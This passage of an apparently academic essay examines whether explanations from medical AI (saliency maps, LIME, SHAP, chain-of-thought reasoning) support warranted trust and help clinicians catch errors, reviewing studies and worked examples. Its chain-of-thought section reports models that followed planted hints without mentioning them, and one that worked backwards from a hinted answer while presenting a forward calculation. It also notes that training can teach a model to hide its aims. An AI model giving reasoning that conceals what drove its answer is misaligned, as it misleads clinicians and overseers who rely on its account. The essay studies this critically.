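A less strict view is that trust is compatible with some checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust describes people who monitor those they trust to reduce their risk, and suggests that more monitoring may mean less trust only past a certain threshold. Ferrario and Loi can accept this because they allow for degrees of monitoring and use "low" and "high" only for simplicity.

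A different definition of trust creates more difficulty for this view. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a panel of experts agreed that trusting an AI means giving it discretionary power over a specific healthcare task, much as Nickel proposed. For example, a hospital might let an AI clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and audit a sample of them every month. The AI would have discretion over each X-ray even though the hospital monitored its work. If explanations helped convince the hospital that it could safely delegate this task, they would support trust in the AI on the panel's definition, even if the hospital didn't reduce its audits. The panel agrees with Ferrario and Loi that only warranted trust is worth promoting.

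Ferrario has since loosened the connection between trust and monitoring. In the 2025 article on reliance, Ferrario describes Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the AI when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, but he takes much longer because he reads the AI's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His decisions are as good as his colleagues', but he trusts the AI less because his reliance is less efficient.

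Bob gradually understands the AI better, but hospital policy still requires him to run a series of checks. Ferrario now says that Bob's trust can rise anyway, because it depends on his confidence in the AI as well as on the effort he spends monitoring it. This accounts for the case of the surgeon's checklist. It also means that an explanation could increase trust by justifying greater confidence, even if the user kept checking as much as before.

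Explanations also have a larger role in Ferrario's later work. The 2024 article on credences includes them in what a physician may consider when assessing a system. The 2025 article adds that consulting technical information about an AI takes effort, which lowers trust at the time, but that what the doctor learns may later justify relying on the AI with less monitoring or none. Ferrario proposes a study to test whether explanations have this effect over repeated use. The idea is close to the objection about checking now and trusting later, which Ferrario and Loi dismissed in 2022.

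Explanations might also reduce monitoring by making it faster. Suppose a dermatologist disagrees with a classifier about 100 lesions and discusses each with a colleague for ten minutes, which takes 1,000 minutes. With heat maps, she spends one minute on each map and needs the colleague for only 40 of the lesions, which takes 500 minutes in total. She now monitors half as much, but only because she can check the classifier faster. She hasn't come to believe that it is more trustworthy, so the case doesn't meet Ferrario and Loi's definition of fostering trust. The time saved is still a benefit if the maps lead her to discuss the right 40 lesions.

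### Accepting one result

An explanation can sometimes justify accepting an output even if the user doesn't know whether the AI is reliable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts whether a maze has a way out. If it outputs only "yes", a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the person can check whether the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. If it does, the answer is correct, even if the AI is wrong about most other mazes.

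Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is quick. Fok and Weld think explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer. It then hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer, because the path shows that there is a way out even if the AI guessed it.

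Some medical findings are a little like the maze. If an AI reports a fracture and marks a thin line on the X-ray, a radiologist who had overlooked the line may recognise it as a fracture once she sees it. She is then justified in accepting the output because of what she can see, not because she trusts the AI. This is compatible with Ferrario and Loi's account, since she has monitored the AI and found that it was right. The case also shows that an explanation can justify using one of an AI's outputs without increasing general trust in the AI.

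This kind of check can often confirm that something is present, but not that it is absent. A highlighted path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. If an AI says that an X-ray shows no fracture, it has no fracture line to mark, so the radiologist would have to search the whole image herself. Predictions are even harder to check, because an X-ray taken today can't show whether a patient will die within a year. Fok and Weld include medical applications among the tasks for which explanations usually don't let people verify the answer.

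The dermatologist's heat map gave her a reason to doubt the classifier's answer, but it couldn't have shown that the answer was correct. Such an explanation protects patients only if the signs that make clinicians suspicious appear mostly when the AI is wrong.

### Explanations as a proxy for the pair's accuracy

Ferrario and Loi give another reason to link explanations with trust in the physician and AI as a pair. Developers can test an AI on huge numbers of cases, but data on how well particular physicians use it are harder to collect. Even if hospitals had such data, they probably wouldn't show them to patients, because the data would embarrass unreliable physicians. A patient who can't find out how accurate the pair is may therefore treat explainability as a proxy for the pair's reliability.

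Such data are hard to collect but not impossible. Hospitals that use DERM to assess skin lesions have recorded how often second readers overturned its decisions, and biopsies can later show who was right. The pair's accuracy depends on three numbers:

pair accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides, and c is the share of its errors that she corrects. The first term covers cases where the AI was right and she followed it, and the second covers cases where it was wrong and she corrected it.

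Suppose, using invented figures, that explanations help a dermatologist catch more of the AI's errors, raising c from 0.30 to 0.50, but also make her a little too suspicious, raising f from 0.02 to 0.05. If the AI is right about 90% of lesions, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 20 more of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 27 more of its 900 correct outputs. The pair's accuracy therefore falls from 91.2% to 90.5%.

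If the AI is right about only 70% of lesions, the same changes raise the pair's accuracy from 77.6% to 81.5%. There are now 300 errors to catch, so she corrects 60 more of them and wrongly overrides only 21 more correct outputs. In general, explanations help if:

(1 − a) × increase in c > a × increase in f

With these figures, explanations help as long as the AI is less than about 87% accurate. For explanations of a more accurate AI to help, clinicians need to be more selective in what they doubt. At 95% accuracy, c would have to rise by more than 19 percentage points for every point f rose.

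If the 20 extra corrections all caught missed cancers and the 27 extra mistakes all led to unnecessary biopsies, patients would probably be better off with explanations even though the pair's accuracy had fallen. The formula assumes that a clinician who overrides an error replaces it with the right answer. This is true when there are only two possible answers, but a doctor choosing among 20 possible diagnoses may reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another.

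The proxy is useful only if explanations usually improve the joint performance of clinician and AI, and the evidence from experiments outside medicine and on general decision-making is not encouraging. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies, and explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform both people alone and AI alone in only five of them. In all five, the explanation let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed this, so the perfect match with their theory is weaker evidence for it than it seems, but the low number of successes doesn't depend on their judgment.

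In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 48.8% of the time, although their confidence had grown during the experiment. They would have done far better by always following the AI, which they knew was right about 76% of the time.

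Explanations can also improve the pair's decisions without helping anyone catch errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. In the formula, f fell from about 0.30 to 0.25. The experiment found no measurable change in how often people overrode wrong advice, and no evidence that explanations helped them distinguish it from correct advice. The odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, but the explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to follow the AI, whereas Ferrario and Loi expect explanations to make clinicians doubt it when they should.

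*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how similar overall accuracy can conceal such effects. Accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions, but people who saw predicted outcomes as explanations seemed to override fewer of the AI's mistakes. A hospital should therefore measure f and c separately. How often its doctors follow the AI is even less informative than their overall accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers for each patient, an AI is right about six of nine patients, and a doctor follows it for six. She gets all nine right if those are the six the AI is right about, but only three right if they include all three of its errors.

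Ferrario and Loi argue that a physician shouldn't prefer an explainable AI to a black box with better test results. By the same reasoning, it seems that a patient shouldn't prefer a physician-AI pair with explanations to one without them that makes fewer harmful mistakes. Once a hospital has measured a pair's performance, the patient would no longer need explanations as evidence that the pair is reliable, though explanations may still help make it reliable.

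The proxy may still be useful for judging individual clinicians. If a dermatologist sees 500 lesions in a year with an AI that is 90% accurate, the AI will make about 50 errors. If she corrects 15 of them, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. If she corrects 25, it could be from 37% to 63%. The ranges overlap, so a year's data might not show whether explanations had helped her. A hospital can get a clearer answer by combining results from many dermatologists, but this tells a patient less about his own dermatologist.

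A patient's trust may also fail the test for warranted trust. Suppose a hospital advertises "explainable AI" and then secretly replaces the heat maps with random red patches. Its dermatologists might catch fewer errors, but patients would probably trust them as much as before because the advertisement would be the same. Ferrario and Loi accept that public trust might rest on good proxies and still be unwarranted, and they suggest that new institutions could audit clinician-AI pairs. They wonder whether so much control would be compatible with high public trust. It could be, because a patient who relies on a competent auditor has less need to check the doctor himself.

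## Whether explanations show what the model actually did

A dermatologist who rejects a malignant label because the heat map highlights ink assumes that the ink caused the model to choose that label. If the map is unfaithful, the ink may have made no difference, and she may be rejecting a correct label. How safe her assumption is depends partly on how the software made the map.

### How saliency maps work

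The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. The software works this out for every pixel and colours the ones with the largest values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the score. If a model calculated S = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient would be 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, whatever their values, and it would describe the model perfectly.

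Suppose an image classifier's melanoma score rises steeply as a lesion's border becomes more irregular, then levels off at 0.99. When the border is already very irregular, changing it slightly hardly affects the score. The gradient there is close to zero, so a gradient-based saliency map leaves the border blank, even though the border is the reason the score is so high.

Different explanation methods can produce different maps for the same photograph and label. Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, gradually turns it into the photograph and adds up the gradients along the way. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network, where each unit responds to a whole region of the image, so it produces soft blobs instead of scattered pixels. Guided backpropagation throws away negative values as it works back through the network, which gives sharp, detailed pictures.

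### LIME and SHAP

LIME explains a model's output without examining the model's inner workings. It makes many slightly altered versions of a patient's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the patient's real data. The doctor sees the numbers in this formula. For a photograph, LIME makes the altered versions by hiding patches of the image.

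Suppose a model puts the risk of sepsis at 10% for a patient at 37°C, and adds five percentage points times the square of the difference in degrees from that temperature. The risk is 30% at both 35°C and 39°C. Around 39°C, each extra degree adds about 20 points, so LIME would show that a higher temperature raises the risk. That is right for small changes, but if a doctor followed LIME's straight line back to 37°C, she would get a risk of −10%. For a patient at 35°C, the line would slope downward. *Justifiability and AI* points out that a straight line touching a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere.

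SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs, using a method that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game. Suppose a model gives a patient with neither fever nor low oxygen a 10% risk of dying. With fever alone the risk is 20%, with low oxygen alone it is 30%, and with both it is 60%. The credit for each finding depends on which one the calculation adds first, so Shapley's method takes the average over both orders:

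| Order | Points from fever | Points from low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 | 40 |
| Low oxygen first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

Fever gets 20 points and low oxygen 30, which together account for the whole rise from 10% to 60%. With more inputs, the credit for input i is the average, over every possible order, of

v(S and i) − v(S)

where S is the set of inputs already added and v is the model's output with those inputs. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion such sets, so SHAP usually estimates the average. It also needs an output for a patient whose temperature, say, is "missing". Software often fills the gap with other patients' values, and may create patients who could not exist, such as a newborn with an adult's blood pressure.

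A doctor who sees the two bars learns that both findings raised this patient's score and that SHAP attributes more of the increase to low oxygen. She may also think that the risk would be 20 points lower without the fever, but the model would lower it by 30 points, to 30%. Another model might give risks of 10%, 30%, 40% and 60% for the same four cases. SHAP would produce the same bars for it, but without the fever this model would put the risk at 40%. The bars don't show that in the original model the two findings together raise the risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects, which may be what the doctor most needs to know.

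The bars also describe the model, not the patient's body. Bringing the fever down with paracetamol might lower the score without making the patient any less likely to die. The bars provide no evidence that 60% is the right figure, either.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) is sympathetic to such methods but cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. The two models above give some idea of why. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that methods designed for a specific question can do much better. For example, if the doctor wants to know what the model would predict without the fever, the software can run the model again without the fever.

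### The critics' case

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so a hospital could use the explanation instead. An explanation that can't replace the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build a similar argument into their definitions in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They hold that an explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if it clearly matched the model, the model would no longer be a black box.

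This is a good argument against presenting LIME's straight line as a description of the whole model. It does not show that every post hoc explanation is partly false, because a statement can be true without being complete. "Without the fever, the model would have put the risk at 30%" is exactly true of the original model, even though nobody could use it in place of the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), who criticize one kind of explanation in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept that a faithful account can leave out most of a model's calculations if it gets the important causes right.

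In a different criticism, reported by Hatherley and colleagues, Boris Babic and colleagues in 2021 called post hoc explanations "fool's gold" that offers only "ersatz" understanding, because they rationalise outputs after the fact. Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the danger with a manager who rejects a proposal to improve the company's technology, citing a lack of money when he really fears for his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but he would still reject it if his staff found the money.

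A doctor could make the same mistake as the staff. If a chart wrongly gives low oxygen as the main reason for a high score, she may expect the score to fall once the patient's oxygen recovers, and misread the situation when it doesn't. One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the stated reason and see whether the output changes.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam's *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) criticises heat maps even when they highlight the right place, because they don't show which feature there mattered to the model, as with the dermatologist's red patch. If a map is hottest over the cloudy patch of pneumonia, a radiologist will probably assume the model used that patch, because she would have. But the same area might also contain the edge of the heart and a texture from the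 scanner. A heat map is therefore most informative when the suspicious feature and the disease are in different places, as when someone has written in ink well away from a lesion. It is much less useful when the suspicious feature is a blur or a scanner texture that covers the whole image.

### Scrambled models and planted clues

Researchers can't mark a heat map right or wrong because nobody knows what the correct map for a real classifier looks like. Adebayo and colleagues instead damaged the classifiers and checked whether the maps changed. Everything a network has learned is in its parameters, so replacing these with random numbers should change a faithful map a great deal. They did this layer by layer, starting from the output, in several networks trained on ordinary photographs and on small pictures of digits and clothes. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which is like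 assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. These networks memorised over 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using labels. With integrated gradients, the pixel values changed, including which pixels counted for the label and which against it, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled much of the network. Someone judging by eye could have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

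So the study is evidence against particular methods, not post hoc explanations in general. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a method shows what the model did, because a program that used the network's parameters to generate random pixel colours would pass easily.

Failing the test may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* mostly used pictures of one main object, and a trained network and a random one may both produce its outline because the picture contains little else. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained models to predict a label that depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation then passed, highlighting the object that mattered. Some newer models also do well on the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier whose maps changed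 greatly when researchers randomised its parameters, but the classifier was not for medical images.

Adriel Saporta and colleagues' *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of disease. All seven methods located disease significantly less well than a radiologist did. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but it fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes. These results are a good reason not to use heat maps to find the edges of a tumour. They are weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the model, because a map may miss the disease either by misrepresenting the model or by correctly showing that the model used something else. For example, a map that correctly revealed a model's reliance on a hospital's tag would score badly, even though the radiologist would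 need to know about that reliance.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this ambiguity by adding the misleading clue themselves. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after putting a hospital tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty. They trained other models on images with stripes or blurred backgrounds, and also used knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on a clue if adding it to images the model had labelled differently changed more than 85% of those predictions to the label paired with the clue in training.

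When the researchers knew what the clue was and examined images that contained it, the heat maps could reveal a tag or stripes but were less effective at revealing blur. When they used only images without the clue, none of the methods reliably showed that the model was faulty. Some maps also suggested that a model relied on the clue when it didn't.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using various dog-breed classifiers. No explanation helped people detect the planted clue unless the researchers had warned them about such clues. Even with a warning, only one method seemed to help, and only when the clue was visible. That method measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user names, such as stripes.

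*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown clues. Dermatologists also know far more about skin than these participants presumably knew about dogs. But if a classifier has learned to associate ink with cancer, a heat map of a photograph without ink may look normal. A dermatologist could see many such maps before she had any reason to suspect a problem.

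### What language models write about their reasoning

Unlike a heat map, a language model's written reasoning can help produce the answer. The model writes out its steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. But the question is also part of the input, and the model may get the answer from it through calculations that never appear in the text. Medical researchers often overlook this possibility. Barez and colleagues sampled recent papers on chain of thought and found that 14 of the 35 about medical AI depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model worked.

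Barez and colleagues require, among other things, that the written steps affect the answer and include every critical cause of it. Researchers have tested both requirements with medical questions.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The figure was about 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was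 wrong.

These tests, which remove one step of the reasoning at a time, probably make it look less faithful than it is. A doctor might diagnose meningitis from a fever, a stiff neck and a rash, and would make the same diagnosis if any one of the three were missing. By this standard, none of the three affected her diagnosis, even though she based it on all of them together. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on faithfulness.

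Overlapping clues may also explain the surprising result for right answers, since an easy question often contains several clues to the same disease. But if an answer is little better than a guess, any change to the question may change it. When Bolla and colleagues rephrased their questions, one of the models they tested gave a different answer to about half of them.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also looked at what models wrote after a change to the question. In one example, they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness. The model still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. Across 11 models, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer.

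Two clinicians checked 197 altered questions and thought the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer was usually not a mistake. It is more worrying that the reasoning rarely mentioned the new detail, although a model might take a patient's new age into account without saying so. Xu and colleagues also cut or altered the written steps, and this hardly affected accuracy in most of the 14 models they tested.

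They call such reasoning "decorative" because it doesn't drive the answer. They don't conclude that it is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what did drive the answer, and they accept that it may still help a reader check the result. Most of their models were small, and asking the models to reason step by step generally didn't improve their accuracy. A model's reasoning may have more influence on problems that it couldn't solve without writing out the steps.

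Tests with hints give clearer evidence that a model's stated reasoning can leave out a critical cause of its answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question saying that a particular wrong answer was correct. The three models gave that answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. In tests outside medicine that Barez and colleagues report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Newer models may acknowledge hints at different rates.

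In a clinic, the hint might be a family doctor's guess. Suppose a referral letter says "probably eczema", and a language model bases its diagnosis on that guess but cites only the rash in its explanation. A dermatologist who reads the explanation will think the model and the family doctor reached the same diagnosis independently, and she will be more confident in it than she should be.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes reasoning incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. When they allowed models more computation, the share of hints mentioned rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. In the eczema case, the guess might have led the model to look for signs of eczema, and the signs it listed might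 really have supported its answer. The omission therefore wouldn't make the whole argument false, but the dermatologist would still not know that the two opinions weren't independent.

Researchers can sometimes find what a model's written explanation leaves out by examining the network itself. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation that gave 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to a number that would give that answer. The same approach might one day show whether a diagnosis came from the patient's rash or from the referral letter. For now, the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, and a hospital that uses a company's model over the internet usually can't examine its internal activity.

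Good reasoning in an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and on how well their reasoning matched that of an expert panel. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85, and the study concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. But a model that recognised pneumonia by a shortcut and then wrote a textbook argument for it would score high on both. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in such evaluations, and points out that a checklist can verify only what is in the text. To find out why a model gave an answer, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds. They can also compare a model's reasoning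 about similar patients. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) did this and found that models reasoned inconsistently about them.

### Useful approximations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that doctors can benefit from them anyway. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who observes that science relies on models and idealisations that are literally false. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it predicts well how the pressure in a tyre rises as the air warms. An approximate explanation might similarly give a doctor functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how a change in a system's input will change its output. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions.

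Oh defends post hoc methods on similar grounds, but for scientific research, where an explanation can suggest a hypothesis that scientists then test. This defence is harder to apply to a doctor who has to decide about a biopsy the same day. A dermatologist also seldom has any idea when a heat map fails, whereas chemists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressures and roughly by how much.

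Developers could provide some of this information. For example, they could make 1,000 slightly altered versions of a patient's record and report that LIME's line came within two percentage points of the model's risk for 950 of them. A doctor would then have good reason to rely on the line for small changes like these, but not for large ones.

Hatherley and colleagues also raise the double-standard objection, since doctors' explanations are often biased or overconfident. Barez and colleagues reply, much as Funer did, that in critical fields people can check a human expert's account against other evidence, whereas researchers often use a model's reasoning without doing so. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may examine a model's internal workings in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. These are good reasons to check a model's account and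 try to make it more faithful, but they don't show that an imperfect account is useless to a doctor who does check it.

### How much faithfulness trust needs

How faithful an explanation has to be depends on what the doctor uses it for. If a language model's explanation cites a dangerous interaction between two of her patient's drugs, she can look it up, so faithfulness matters as little as it did in Fok and Weld's maze example.

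Faithfulness matters much more if a clinician uses the explanation as evidence about the model. Suppose ink in the image drives 50 of a classifier's 1,000 labels. The heat maps highlight ink in 40 of these cases, but also in 95 of the other 950. Ink therefore drove the label in only 40 of the 135 cases where it was highlighted, or about 30%. Highlighted ink might be a good reason to examine the lesion again, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the label.

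A hospital checking a model for hidden bias needs an explanation that is complete as well as accurate. If the model's outputs depend on six factors, including the patient's race, an accurate account of the other five could lead the hospital to think the model is fair.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that even faithful reasoning would not justify a clinical decision. An explanation can describe exactly how a model reached a wrong answer, and a doctor must also weigh evidence from other sources. Like London, they want evidence from clinical studies, and they think doctors should ideally know which kinds of cases a system is more likely to get wrong. They would discourage people from asking language models for reasons.

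This advice seems too strict. A doctor who asks for reasons may get a claim she can look up, such as the drug interaction. If a model has confused two patients' test results, a faithful account of its reasoning could help her find the mistake. Lack and colleagues doubt that doctors use explanations this way, and cite research in which explanations seemed to make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

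## Whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad

If explanations work as their supporters hope, clinicians who see them will reject more of an AI's wrong advice without rejecting much more of its right advice. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians an AI's advice about past patients, with or without explanations, and comparing their decisions with the correct diagnoses. Researchers have now run dozens of experiments on explanations and clinicians, but many of them couldn't have tested this.

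### What an experiment has to measure

Measuring the effect of explanations requires a comparison with doctors who see the same AI without them. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The predictions alone accounted for 5.2 points of the six-point gain, and the 0.8 points added with the heat maps were too few to distinguish from chance.

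Researchers also need to count responses to right and wrong advice separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation its authors acknowledge. In such a test, even a nonsensical explanation will improve doctors' accuracy if it makes them more willing to follow the advice.

Researchers have trouble including enough wrong advice in a study. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes about two mistakes in 20 cases, which is too few to learn much from. Researchers can plant extra errors or make the model worse, but then doctors see far more bad advice than they would at work and may become unusually suspicious.

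Ratings of trust don't show whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad, since uninformative explanations can earn ratings about as high as real ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that labels what it identifies as well-established signs of melanoma and marks where they are on the image. Dermatologists' trust and confidence rose, but that doesn't show whether they became better at spotting the system's mistakes.

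### A deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an AI is badly wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop exchanging enough oxygen or carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

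Each clinician judged two patients without AI and then six with it. An ordinary model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made the other three. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

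Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the clinicians who saw explanations were still much less accurate than they had been without AI.

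The maps should have revealed the AI's bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map for a patient who didn't have pneumonia. It highlights features outside the lungs that reveal age, such as bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Ferrario and Loi imagined a dermatologist who notices that the pixels marked as important are far from the lesion and sensibly ignores the classifier. Jabbour's clinicians had much the same opportunity to notice a problem, but as a group they gained little from it.

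Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To catch the error, a doctor had to know that the bright areas had driven the prediction, realise that bones are poor evidence of pneumonia, and then give the prediction less weight. If she failed at any of these steps, the explanation would not change her accuracy.

The experiment doesn't prove that the maps were useless. Their true effect with the biased model could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and a gain of 7.2 would undo nearly two-thirds of the damage. The experiment also tested only heat maps, and the clinicians were not specialists in reading X-rays.

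The table allows a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Suppose a hospital's AI behaves like the ordinary model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Without explanations, clinicians would do better with the AI than without it only if the biased behaviour affected fewer than about 20% of patients, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. With heat maps, the limit rises to about 33%. The gap between these limits is very uncertain, and a hospital that didn't know how often its AI was biased couldn't tell whether it was below either one.

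### Reasons in words

A language model can describe what it claims to see in a scan, which gives a radiologist more to check than a patch of colour. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients, in their own words, from short descriptions and CT or MRI scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three each received GPT-4's output in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

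| Type of advice | How often the AI was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. This is among the best results for explanations in medicine. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

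The last column of the table gives little support to that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, which they followed 25% or 31% of the time, depending on whether the brief text accompanying it was right. The reasoning appears to prevent errors only when compared with the list of five, which seems to have made people forget that the answer might not be on it. Every wrong diagnosis in the reasoning group came with faulty reasoning, so the radiologists had errors in the reasoning to find. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it slightly more often if the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than if it was right (90.8%). There were too few cases to conclude much from that difference, but it isn't what we would expect if they were checking each step.

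Part of the advantage probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 15 correct diagnoses out of 20 to 16. That could add up to about five percentage points to the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice, out of a total advantage of 7.2. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists shown the reasoning still did better than those shown only the diagnosis. But when they kept only the patients for whom the advice was equally good in every group, they found no significant effect. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with only the diagnosis.

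They point out that this second analysis leaves out the patients for whom AI support made the most difference. That is a reasonable defence, and with only 23 or 24 radiologists in each of the two main groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. It supports giving radiologists GPT-4's reasoning rather than either of the other two outputs, because that output as a whole worked best. It is much weaker evidence that they could use the reasoning to recognise bad advice. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the result may not hold for more accurate ones.

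Lack and colleagues expect step-by-step reasoning to have a worse effect. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system resemble a person thinking, and that people may then defer to it as they would to an expert. Spitzer's experiment showed no sign of this deference when the advice was wrong, at least compared with a diagnosis given without explanation.

### Radiologists, sonographers and an emergency department

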